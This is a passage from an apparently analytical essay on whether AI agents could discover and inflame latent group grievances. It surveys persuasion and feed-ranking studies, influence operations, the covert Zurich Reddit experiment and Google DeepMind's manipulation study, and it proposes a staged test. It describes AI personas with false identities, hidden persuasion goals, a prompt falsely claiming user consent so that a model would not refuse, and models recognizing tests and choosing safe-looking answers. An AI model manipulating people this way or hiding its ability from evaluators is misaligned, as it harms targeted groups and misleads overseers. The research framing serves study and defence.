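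Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points but left its ability to reduce belief about the same. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

These safeguards may do less against a grievance based on real events. About 91% of the participants' theories were false, so a model that had to be accurate could not use most of its best material. Requiring accuracy would not restrict a model that brought up the drowned valleys, and a correction or fact-check would have no false claim to rebut.

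### Outcomes nobody has measured

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured whether talking with AI makes people more hostile to a group with which their own has a violent history. The closest are the studies of immigration and party politics, but those divisions are already prominent in American politics, so the studies can't show whether AI could activate a latent one.

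Researchers have also not reported whether an AI conversation makes people more afraid of their neighbours, less willing to trade with them or more willing to excuse an attack on them. Nor do they know whether people who hear a grievance from a chatbot pass it on to friends. Costello and colleagues found that when an AI promoted a conspiracy theory, participants' belief in it rose substantially, but the mock social media posts they wrote changed little. A historical grievance might spread more easily, because people can share it without seeming gullible.

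It isn't clear whether a violent past would make people easier or harder to influence, since the radio studies in Croatia and Germany had conflicting results. In a place with such a past, an experiment that tried to calm people would be easier to justify than one that tried to provoke them. But its success would not show that the same model could also provoke them, since the chatbot that made white Americans see immigrants as less separate could not measurably make them see immigrants as more separate.

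## What feeds and influence operations have done in practice

Social media companies have run optimizers on real audiences for more than a decade. A feed-ranking system predicts how likely a user is to react to each existing post, and shows the posts with the highest predictions first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's system as of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Angry replies count as replies, so a score based on these predictions is close to the total-reaction score that ranked the message about the drowned valleys above the one about leaks.

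### What ranking puts in front of people

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten posts the ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The user rated all of them in random order. Compared with the recent posts, the ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking had picked.

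Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and others built their own feeds and tested them on 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of Twitter, in the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Ranking a feed for engagement, rather than putting the newest posts first, raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. If the ranking method stayed the same, the difference must have come from what people were posting and how they reacted. Auditors who stopped on election day would have seen less than half of the later effect.

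Users of the engagement-ranked feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but they posted, liked and shared no differently from the other users.

It isn't clear that hostility itself attracts the extra attention. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) reports an experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. However, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that hostile political posts on X (formerly Twitter) got no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts as a whole got more than other posts. If that is typical, an agent seeking attention has a reason to write about politics, but not necessarily to attack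 opponents.

### Feelings towards the other party

Piccardi and colleagues also tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. One group saw about 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another got about 11 extra a day. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards the other party, the first group ended 2.1 points warmer than its control group and the second ended 2.5 points colder. Both results were only just statistically significant.

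A longer experiment found a slightly smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings designed to be less divisive or more informative on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 Americans over six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Support for partisan violence did not change detectably. The browser extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might have a larger effect. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so such rankings don't always reduce use.

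Earlier experiments, run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one did not change polarization or political attitudes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a later critique, objects that the published conclusions did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud.

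Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching off a ranking system may not undo its earlier effects. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off.

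That asymmetry weakens every null result from turning an algorithm off. But feelings towards the two parties did not change in either direction in this experiment, even though opinions did. Researchers have detected changes in those feelings mainly when they altered the kinds of posts people saw, and those changes were only a point or two on a 100-point scale.

### Hostility to a religious minority

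American political parties are a poor stand-in for groups like the Orrin and the Tesk. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied a more relevant division, hostility toward India's Muslim minority, among 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. The platform replaced the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million of them. Kalra counted views of posts that software had classified as both political and abusive, a combination she used to identify attacks on Muslims.

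Over a month, the average user with the random feed saw 27% fewer abusive posts, partly because people used the platform less. Users with the ordinary feed saw about 19 abusive posts out of 247 (7.7%), while those with the random feed saw about 14 out of 212 (6.5%). On average, personalization raised the abusive share of the feed only modestly.

The average combines very different effects on different users. Among users who had previously seen the most abusive posts, those with the random feed saw 49% fewer than the 38 seen with the ordinary feed. Among those who had previously seen the fewest, users with the random feed saw about 13 instead of 10. The Indian ranking system had been showing more hostile posts to people who responded to them than to people who didn't. It needed no theory of religious conflict to do this, because it had each user's viewing history. The agent in the water-pipe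 example would do the same if it could send the message about the valleys only to the 15% who cared.

The random feed did not make people less hostile in any way Kalra could measure. Her survey found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. People with the random feed were also 18% more likely to share an abusive post when they saw one. Kalra concluded that users' existing tastes mattered much more than what the feed showed them. But this experiment also switched an algorithm off, so it can't show whether years of personalized feeds had helped form those tastes.

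The platform would have little reason to make the change permanent, since time spent on it fell by 35%. Some of the people most interested in abusive posts also said they were spending more time on other apps.

### Facebook in Myanmar

People who argue that ranking systems can contribute to mass violence usually cite Myanmar. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

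Investigators found that hatred of the Rohingya was widespread on Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was the internet. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective", and the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

The army also used the platform deliberately. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that military personnel had run Facebook pages disguised as fan pages and news sites. In 2017 they warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and told Muslims that Buddhist nationalists were organizing against them. Rumours like these exploit each group's uncertainty about what the other intended, which de Figueiredo and Weingast thought drove people to support extremists.

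The ranking system's contribution has to be inferred. The UN mission said that the effect of Facebook posts on real violence still needed a thorough independent examination, and regretted that the company had not provided data on hate speech in Myanmar. In 2022 Amnesty International argued, partly from leaked company documents, that Facebook's algorithms had amplified anti-Rohingya content and contributed substantially to the atrocities. Such documents can show what employees knew about divisive content in general, but not what would have happened in Myanmar with a chronological feed.

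Ranking may not have been decisive. Soldiers carried out much of the violence under orders, and the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Social media can still affect violence by civilians. Kalra cites research by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who found that reductions in social media use led to fewer anti-immigrant hate crimes. Their finding concerns social media use as a whole, so the harm might occur however posts are ranked.

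In Myanmar, as in Rwanda, the division was already violent, so the case provides evidence about whether an optimizer can worsen an open conflict but almost no evidence about whether it can find a latent one.

### The Internet Research Agency

Some operations deliberately chose which social divisions to exploit. The best documented was run by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with close links to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans online. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019), most of the agency's activity aimed to worsen existing tensions over issues such as race, immigration and gun rights. It targeted African Americans more than any other group.

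WABE's *Senate Report* states that over 66% of the agency's Facebook content contained a term related to race, but the BBC's *Russian trolls' chief target was 'black US voters' in 2016* gives the figure as a share of the agency's Facebook adverts. One of the agency's pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements.

The agency also got people to act. Its staff persuaded Americans who did not know whom they were dealing with to sign petitions, share personal information and teach self-defence classes. In May 2016 two of its Facebook pages, one posing as Texan patriots and the other as American Muslims, called opposing protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to both.

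Anyone who follows American news could have chosen these themes, so the operators did not need to discover a fault line, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they tried.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), the best study of the influence campaign's effects, found none. It matched the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans with surveys the same people answered during the 2016 election campaign. 1% of them accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Like the covert assistant that argued about basic income, the agency had trouble reaching people.

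Exposure had no detectable relationship with people's policy views, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The estimated change in Donald Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

This is good evidence that the agency's tweets did not win Trump many votes, although the study was observational. It is much weaker evidence about racial division. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, so the study provides little evidence about Black Americans, who mostly vote Democratic and were the agency's main target. The study also covered only Twitter, and "Blacktivist" was also a Facebook page. It measured policy positions, perceptions of the candidates and votes, which might not have shown whether Black and white Americans had come to trust each other less.

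Eady and colleagues add that the reaction to a foreign campaign can have its own effects, such as making people doubt that an election was fair. An operation could therefore persuade almost nobody and still damage trust once journalists expose it.

### AI swarms

In their 2025 paper, Schroeder and colleagues argue that the Internet Research Agency was held back by the cost and slowness of human labour, and that AI could remove those limits. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

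- keep persistent identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying what they say,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

A swarm of fake accounts would be an optimizing agent if it adapted to responses. If it tried hundreds of themes and kept those that drew a reaction, it might discover the drowned valleys by itself, whereas a thousand accounts repeating a slogan about the Tesk would be carrying out somebody's existing plan.

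Schroeder and colleagues concluded in their paper on Africa that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The paper describes four levels of AI use in these operations. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, they direct a group of AI personas. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less human supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise their own intermediate goals.

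People choose the themes of operations on the first two levels, so only the third and fourth levels are relevant to whether an agent would find a fault line.

Schroeder and colleagues consider mixed operations the more immediate danger, partly because people can contribute accounts that others already trust. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. They also mention a report of a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X.

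Their two case studies differ mainly in who controls the flow of information, and in Mali nobody does. The army, Tuareg-led movements, a jihadist group, foreign governments and contractors all promote rival accounts of the war, and citizen journalists often report events that no one can verify. In a survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% said they worried about censorship or censored themselves. The rival accounts draw on themes such as betrayal and liberation, so an automated campaign would have plenty of material to copy. The paper covers Mali because harm seemed especially likely there, and its account of what swarms might do is a forecast.

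The Ethiopian government is a major organizer of online influence. During the war of 2020–2022, it and its supporters portrayed its opponent, the Tigray People's Liberation Front, as a threat to the country's existence. Researchers have since described a government "media army" with paid activists and influencers. Such an organization already does much of what a swarm would do, including assigning roles and adapting to events, so AI could simply make it faster and cheaper.

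AI has also been used to promote a historical grievance in Ethiopia. The country lost its coastline when Eritrea became independent in 1993, and its leaders now campaign for access to the Red Sea. AI-generated images, videos, voices and songs supporting the campaign have circulated on X and TikTok, and former officials and pro-government accounts have amplified some of them. People, not an AI, seem to have chosen this theme, and the grievance concerns a neighbouring country more than a group within Ethiopia. Schroeder and colleagues don't report measuring whether the material changed anyone's views.

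### What AI companies have caught

In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial service had misused its model Claude to run about 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude helped write the content and decided when an account should like, share or comment on a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. They mostly promoted moderate views that suited the clients, rather than hunting for grievances.

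In June 2025 OpenAI reported an operation of Chinese origin that had generated posts on both sides of divisive issues in American politics. This resembles the Internet Research Agency's approach, except that software wrote the posts. OpenAI's investigators said that the operations they had disrupted generally did not reach many real people, and that using AI had not brought them more engagement.

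Both reports describe operators directing the model, and neither shows any sign that the model found a division the operators did not already know about. Reach is also only a rough guide to effect, and good studies of effects take time. Eady and colleagues published their study of the 2016 election in January 2023, so a comparable study of the November 2026 US midterms could be years away.

### Grok and South Africa

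On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, answered questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball and television by discussing claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. These claims hold that black South Africans are systematically killing white farmers. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims.

The next day xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions that Grok received with every question. The change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible. It said it would publish Grok's instructions and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

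If that explanation is right, Grok raised the subject because somebody inside the company instructed it to, not because optimization had taught it that the subject attracted attention. One sentence of instructions was enough to put a contested racial grievance into a large number of conversations, faster than any outside operator could have done it.

Users noticed the attempt within hours because the subject had nothing to do with their questions. Someone who wanted Grok to influence people over several months would presumably have made it as discreet as the covert assistant in the basic income experiment, and outsiders might not have found out.

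### Operations that observers miss

Published cases overrepresent clumsy operations, because investigators catch those more easily. Suppose there are 90 clumsy operations and 10 skilful ones, and investigators catch and publish 45 of the clumsy ones but only one of the skilful ones. About 2% of published cases would then be skilful, compared with 10% of all operations. This bias may partly explain the low reach of the operations that AI companies have exposed, although the experiments on exposure would also lead us to expect low reach.

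Even when investigators find an operation, they usually can't tell what would have happened without it. If the Orrin become angrier at the Tesk during a drought while an agent is posting about the reservoir, the agent may have caused the anger, or the drought may have caused it and the agent posted more because people were already responding. When a feed reaches everyone, researchers have no comparison group like the one Rwanda's hills created, unless the company deliberately varies what people see, as the Indian platform did.

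The by-product route is even harder to observe. Investigators look for fake accounts, hidden sponsors and coordinated posting. An openly run campaign for better water pipes would have none of these, even if its agent had drifted towards blaming the Tesk. The drift would appear in the campaign's records of the messages it sent, but the staff might notice only that the messages were working.

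## How the capability could be tested without causing harm

Researchers can learn so little from deployed systems about what causes hostility that they will probably have to test agents deliberately. A fully realistic test would harm real people, and a paper explaining how the agent revived a grievance could help others do the same.

Medical researchers face a similar problem in challenge studies, where they deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares these with studies that expose people to social harms such as conspiracy theories or fake accounts. Under the medical rules it reviews, researchers must show that no safer method would answer the question, give the lowest dose that works, and keep the infection from spreading outside the study.

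The rule about spreading is especially hard to follow in a study of group hostility. An Orrin volunteer can agree to read messages that blame the Tesk for the drowned valleys, but if the messages make her more hostile, she could harm Tesk neighbours who never agreed to take part.

Asking people about a harmful idea can spread it. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment in which answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey let people choose between the theory and another explanation. So asking Orrin villagers in a survey whether they agree that the Tesk ruined the uplands might itself stir up some resentment.

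### The Zurich experiment

The covert experiment on Reddit shows how a test can go wrong even on fairly ordinary topics. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with people on the ChangeMyView forum. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their unsigned summary, describes a system that drafted 16 replies to each post and used a language model to pick the best in a knockout tournament. For some posts, another model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

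Replies that used these guesses changed the poster's mind 18% of the time, replies without them 17%, and human comments 3%. These rates are uncertain because the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which were more than half of the 1,061.

The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The last of these directly used a real group division, since an argument about race may seem more credible when it appears to come from a member of the group concerned.

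Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the AI. The researchers told the moderators that disclosing it would have made the study unfeasible. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the language model's instructions for guessing people's characteristics falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably so that the model wouldn't refuse.

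An ethics committee had reviewed the project after a request in April 2024 to study whether AI could reduce polarization, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the researchers had approval for arguments based on values but never sought it for replies based on personal profiles.

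After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal, but the researchers later decided not to publish. Swissinfo reported that the profiling might also have violated data protection law.

The researchers had reviewed every comment for harm before posting it, but this could not prevent the main harm, which was to the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people there would still trust that they were talking to humans. *How Far Did They Go?* argues more generally that research rules built around individual consent can miss harm to a community. A comment from an AI posing as a Black man may be polite and accurate, but it gives readers a reason to doubt real Black men who comment later.

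The secrecy may not have been necessary. Velez and colleagues told participants in the covert assistant experiment that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, though the participants didn't know which assistants had secret instructions. The warning may have made them harder to persuade, but the researchers still detected a small effect. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said researchers must tell people about risks even when the risks are low.

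### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The largest study of manipulation by an AI model kept the stakes low. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, March 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side of the issue.

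In the explicit steering condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt. In the non-explicit steering condition, it had the same goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

The investment funds, the supplements and the campaign groups that asked for donations were all fictitious. Participants could lose at most a small bonus, such as $3 in the American policy experiment. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and took a compulsory quiz to check that they understood it.

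A second language model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. This large difference in propensity had little effect on participants:

| Public policy experiment | Replies with a manipulative tactic | Opponents who switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 30.3% | about 49% |
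| Non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 46% |
| Cards only | none measured | 31% |

The difference between 49% and 46% could easily be due to chance. In the health experiment, however, 55% switched sides with explicit steering and only 41% with non-explicit steering, so instructions to manipulate sometimes matter. Tests that count manipulative messages and tests that measure their effects can't replace each other.

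Google DeepMind compared how often participants in India, the UK and the US changed their views or agreed to act. The difference was significant in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and another country, and in 5 of the 12 between the UK and the US. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were less likely than the others to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up some of their bonus. In the policy experiment, Americans were more likely than Britons to become more convinced and to donate.

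These comparisons combine people who talked with Gemini and people who only read the cards, so they can't show that AI is more effective in one country than in another. Indian participants might be more willing to sign petitions in general. The policies also differed between countries. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a test in London would predict what happens in rural India.

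One of the eight tactics was "othering and maligning", which includes blaming a group unfairly. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model used this tactic, and less likely where it appealed to fear or guilt. This is suggestive because othering and maligning is the tactic most like blaming the Tesk for the leaks. But the result is only a correlation, and the model may have blamed others mainly in conversations that were already going well. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tactics they examined, and the policies concerned subjects such as farm subsidies and facial recognition.

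Counting such tactics is also difficult. The language model used for the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. An accurate statement that a Tesk-led government flooded the Orrin valleys would probably be hard to classify too, because whether it unfairly blames the Tesk depends on its purpose in the message.

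### A staged test

Researchers could test for fault lines in stages, starting with a stage in which no human reads a divisive message. The design below is a proposal that nobody is known to have run.

In the first stage, researchers would invent 100 societies and write a few pages about each one's history, economy and politics. Each description would include five issues a campaign could use. One would be a planted grievance between two groups, such as the drowned valleys, which everybody remembers but nobody votes on. The others might be bus fares, school hours, hospital queues and a silted harbour.

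Researchers would give the agent an ordinary goal, such as winning votes for new water pipes, and have it choose one issue to build its campaign on. They would score only that choice. The agent would not write any messages, so the test would produce no propaganda that could leak.

An agent that picked at random would choose the grievance in about 20 of the 100 societies. That number would vary by chance, with a standard error of

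√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 societies

If the agent chose the grievance in 42 societies, the result would be

(42 − 20) / 4 = 5.5 standard errors above chance

A random picker would reach 42 less than once in a million tests.

The calculation assumes that the 100 societies are independent. If the researchers wrote only ten and made ten copies of each with different names, the agent might give the same answer for every copy of a society. The test would then have only ten independent results, so the standard error would be about 12.6 out of 100, and 42 would be only 1.7 standard errors above chance.

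An agent might also choose the flood because it is the most dramatic of the five issues. Checking this would require a twin of each society in which a landslide flooded the same valleys and nobody blames the Tesk. If the agent picked the flood in 42 of the original societies and 38 of the twins, it would seem to be choosing the flood for its drama. If it picked the flood in 42 of the originals but only 18 of the twins, it would probably be responding to the grievance, since that difference is almost four standard errors.

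The researchers would also vary the agent's objective, because whether division raises the score depends largely on what is being scored. They could set each group's reactions by formula to know in advance which issue would score best. An agent that chose the grievance only where it won votes would have worked out something about the society, while one that chose it even where it lost votes would be acting on an assumption, perhaps from its training data.

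In some runs, the researchers would ask the agent to divide the society. If it found the grievance in 90 societies when asked, but chose it in only 20 when promoting water pipes, it would be dangerous mainly when someone told it to cause division. If both numbers were high, division as a by-product of other goals would be a concern too. Repeating the test with agents built on different models would show whether they converge on the grievance.

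The search is easy with only five issues. To make it harder, the researchers could hide the grievance among 50 issues in a long archive of invented newspapers and schoolbooks. Random guessing would then be right in only about 2 of 100 societies, so even 10 correct picks would be strong evidence that the agent could find a grievance.

The second stage would test whether the messages work on people, using invented groups or harmless divisions. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they supposedly preferred. The boys gave more money to members of their own group, which suggests that even invented groups can produce favouritism.

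Volunteers could join an online game as Orrin or Tesk, learn the story of the valleys and manage a shared water supply for several rounds. An AI agent would then try to win their votes for a repair plan. After the vote, each Orrin player would decide how to split £1 with a Tesk player. If players gave 45p when the agent had talked about leaks but 35p when it had talked about the valleys, the grievance would have made them less generous to the other group. The researchers would then explain that both peoples were invented.

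No messages about real groups would reach the public at either stage.

### Could the results be trusted?

Results from tests on invented societies may not transfer to real ones. A volunteer assigned to an invented group for 20 minutes has no family history of losses as a member of that group, and can leave it by closing the browser. Google DeepMind's results differed even between real countries, so results from an invented country may not predict what would happen in any real one.

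If agents kept choosing planted grievances, and those grievances made people treat an imaginary group worse, developers would have good reason to restrict the agents without waiting for proof from a real society. If the grievances had no effect, that would be only weakly reassuring, because planted grievances lack the families, schools and memorials that keep real ones alive.

Researchers could also take an old campaign whose effects they know, change the names and dates, and see whether the agent picks the theme that worked. That would test whether agents that do well on invented societies also do well on real ones, without exposing anybody to a new message. The agent might recognize the campaign, though, and answer from memory.

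A model may also recognize that it is being tested and choose bus fares to look safe. *The PIMMUR Principles* audit found that recent models guessed the purpose of most simulations. Most of the models failed to recognize 46% of simulations about polarization, but only 17% of those about strategic games and social dilemmas. Making the task look like ordinary campaign work should help, but it probably won't fool every model.

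The researchers could measure how much recognizing the test affects the agent's choices. After each run, they could show the instructions to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the task was for. Suppose the copy identifies the test in 60 societies and misses it in 40, and the agent had chosen the grievance in 15 of the 60 and 27 of the 40. The total is still 42, but the rate is 25% in the societies where the copy identified the test and 68% in the others. The higher figure may be a better guide to ordinary use, although the two sets of societies could differ in other ways.

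Refusals can hide ability too. Suppose an agent tested on 100 societies refuses to answer for 50 and chooses the grievance in 21 of the others. Counting refusals as safe choices gives a rate of 21%, and ignoring them gives 42%. But if the agent refused because it had spotted the grievance, it may have found the grievance in as many as 71 societies.

One solution is to ask the model to predict which of five issues would change the most votes. It may answer even if it refuses to run a campaign that exploits the drowned valleys. A developer could also test a version of the model without its usual safeguards, on secure computers. This would better measure what a determined operator could do after removing the safeguards, while the ordinary version would show what most customers would get, so the results should include the rates for both.

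### Consent, stopping rules and publication

Before the second stage, volunteers should know that an AI will try to influence how they see a group, and that its claims may be false or one-sided. They don't need to know which tactic the researchers are testing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an earlier version of the study by Costello and colleagues, describes similar safeguards. The consent form warned people that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective debriefing.

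Debriefing would work less well if a study used a real grievance, because there may be no false story to correct. One of the best reasons to use invented groups is that debriefing can remove the target of the hostility by revealing that the groups were made up.

People from the volunteers' own societies still need to review the invented groups. A story about a flooded valley might seem harmless to a committee in London, but not to people in a region where a dam displaced a minority. If the researchers adapt a real dispute, the reviewers should include members of both sides who still live in the area, since emigrants may see the dispute differently.

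Review is stronger when it is binding and comes from more than one institution. For their experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained approval from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and consent from every participant. Because all three institutions are British or American, the same arrangement would be less suitable for a test about another society.

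The researchers also need to decide in advance when they would stop. They might check whether hostility is spreading beyond the game by measuring how much volunteers trust strangers in general, before and after playing, on a 100-point scale. Suppose they run the test in batches of 50 and stop if average trust falls by 3 points in any batch. If individual answers typically vary by about 20 points between the two surveys, the standard error for a batch is

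20 / √50 ≈ 2.8 points

A harmless game would then trigger the rule in about one batch in seven, so the chance of at least one false alarm in ten batches would be almost 80%. Batches of 400 would make false alarms rare, but many more people would play a harmful game before anyone noticed. Small batches seem better, because a false alarm only makes the researchers pause. The researchers should also let people leave at any time without losing their pay.

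Deciding what to publish is harder. Sen and colleagues found that guidelines for medical challenge studies favour sharing results openly, and Hackenburg and colleagues published all their code and replication materials. For the staged test, the researchers could publish the invented societies, the scoring rules, how often each model chose the grievance and how much the second stage changed people's behaviour. They would have more reason to withhold the most effective messages, any model they had trained to write them, and above all a ranking of real grievances by how many votes each could change.

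Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results, and a company that tests its own model has an interest in hiding embarrassing ones. A reasonable compromise would be to register the test's design in advance, publish the overall results whatever they are, and let independent researchers examine the withheld material under supervision.

### What companies and regulators require

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its safety rules (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under version 3.1 of the rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) linked its 10,101-person study to this threshold.

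Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the model's first wide release. If the model reaches a threshold, the company must develop safeguards, write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval before release. The company calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and may change it substantially. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little external accountability.

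The framework doesn't list conflict between groups as a separate risk, though a country close to ethnic violence could presumably count as a high-stakes context. It also recommends against very costly security for manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That may be true of election campaigns, but a rumour can lead to killings within hours where militias are already active.

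The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that the ban applies only when significant harm results or is likely. An ethical experiment can't cause significant harm, so it can provide only indirect evidence of whether a model would violate the ban.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's description of manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations and mentions exploiting protected characteristics. Manipulation that targets an ethnic minority could therefore qualify, but the code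 does not single out conflict between groups or prescribe a test for it.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address persuasion through other measures, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy described persuasion as too poorly understood to include in the company's commitments. Neither document required testing whether a model could inflame divisions between groups. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

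Most of these rules focus on misuse, and Google DeepMind lists its manipulation threshold under that heading. They would apply most clearly to someone who asked an agent to turn the Orrin against the Tesk. They would be harder to apply to an agent that started blaming the Tesk while honestly promoting water pipes, because nobody would have misused it.
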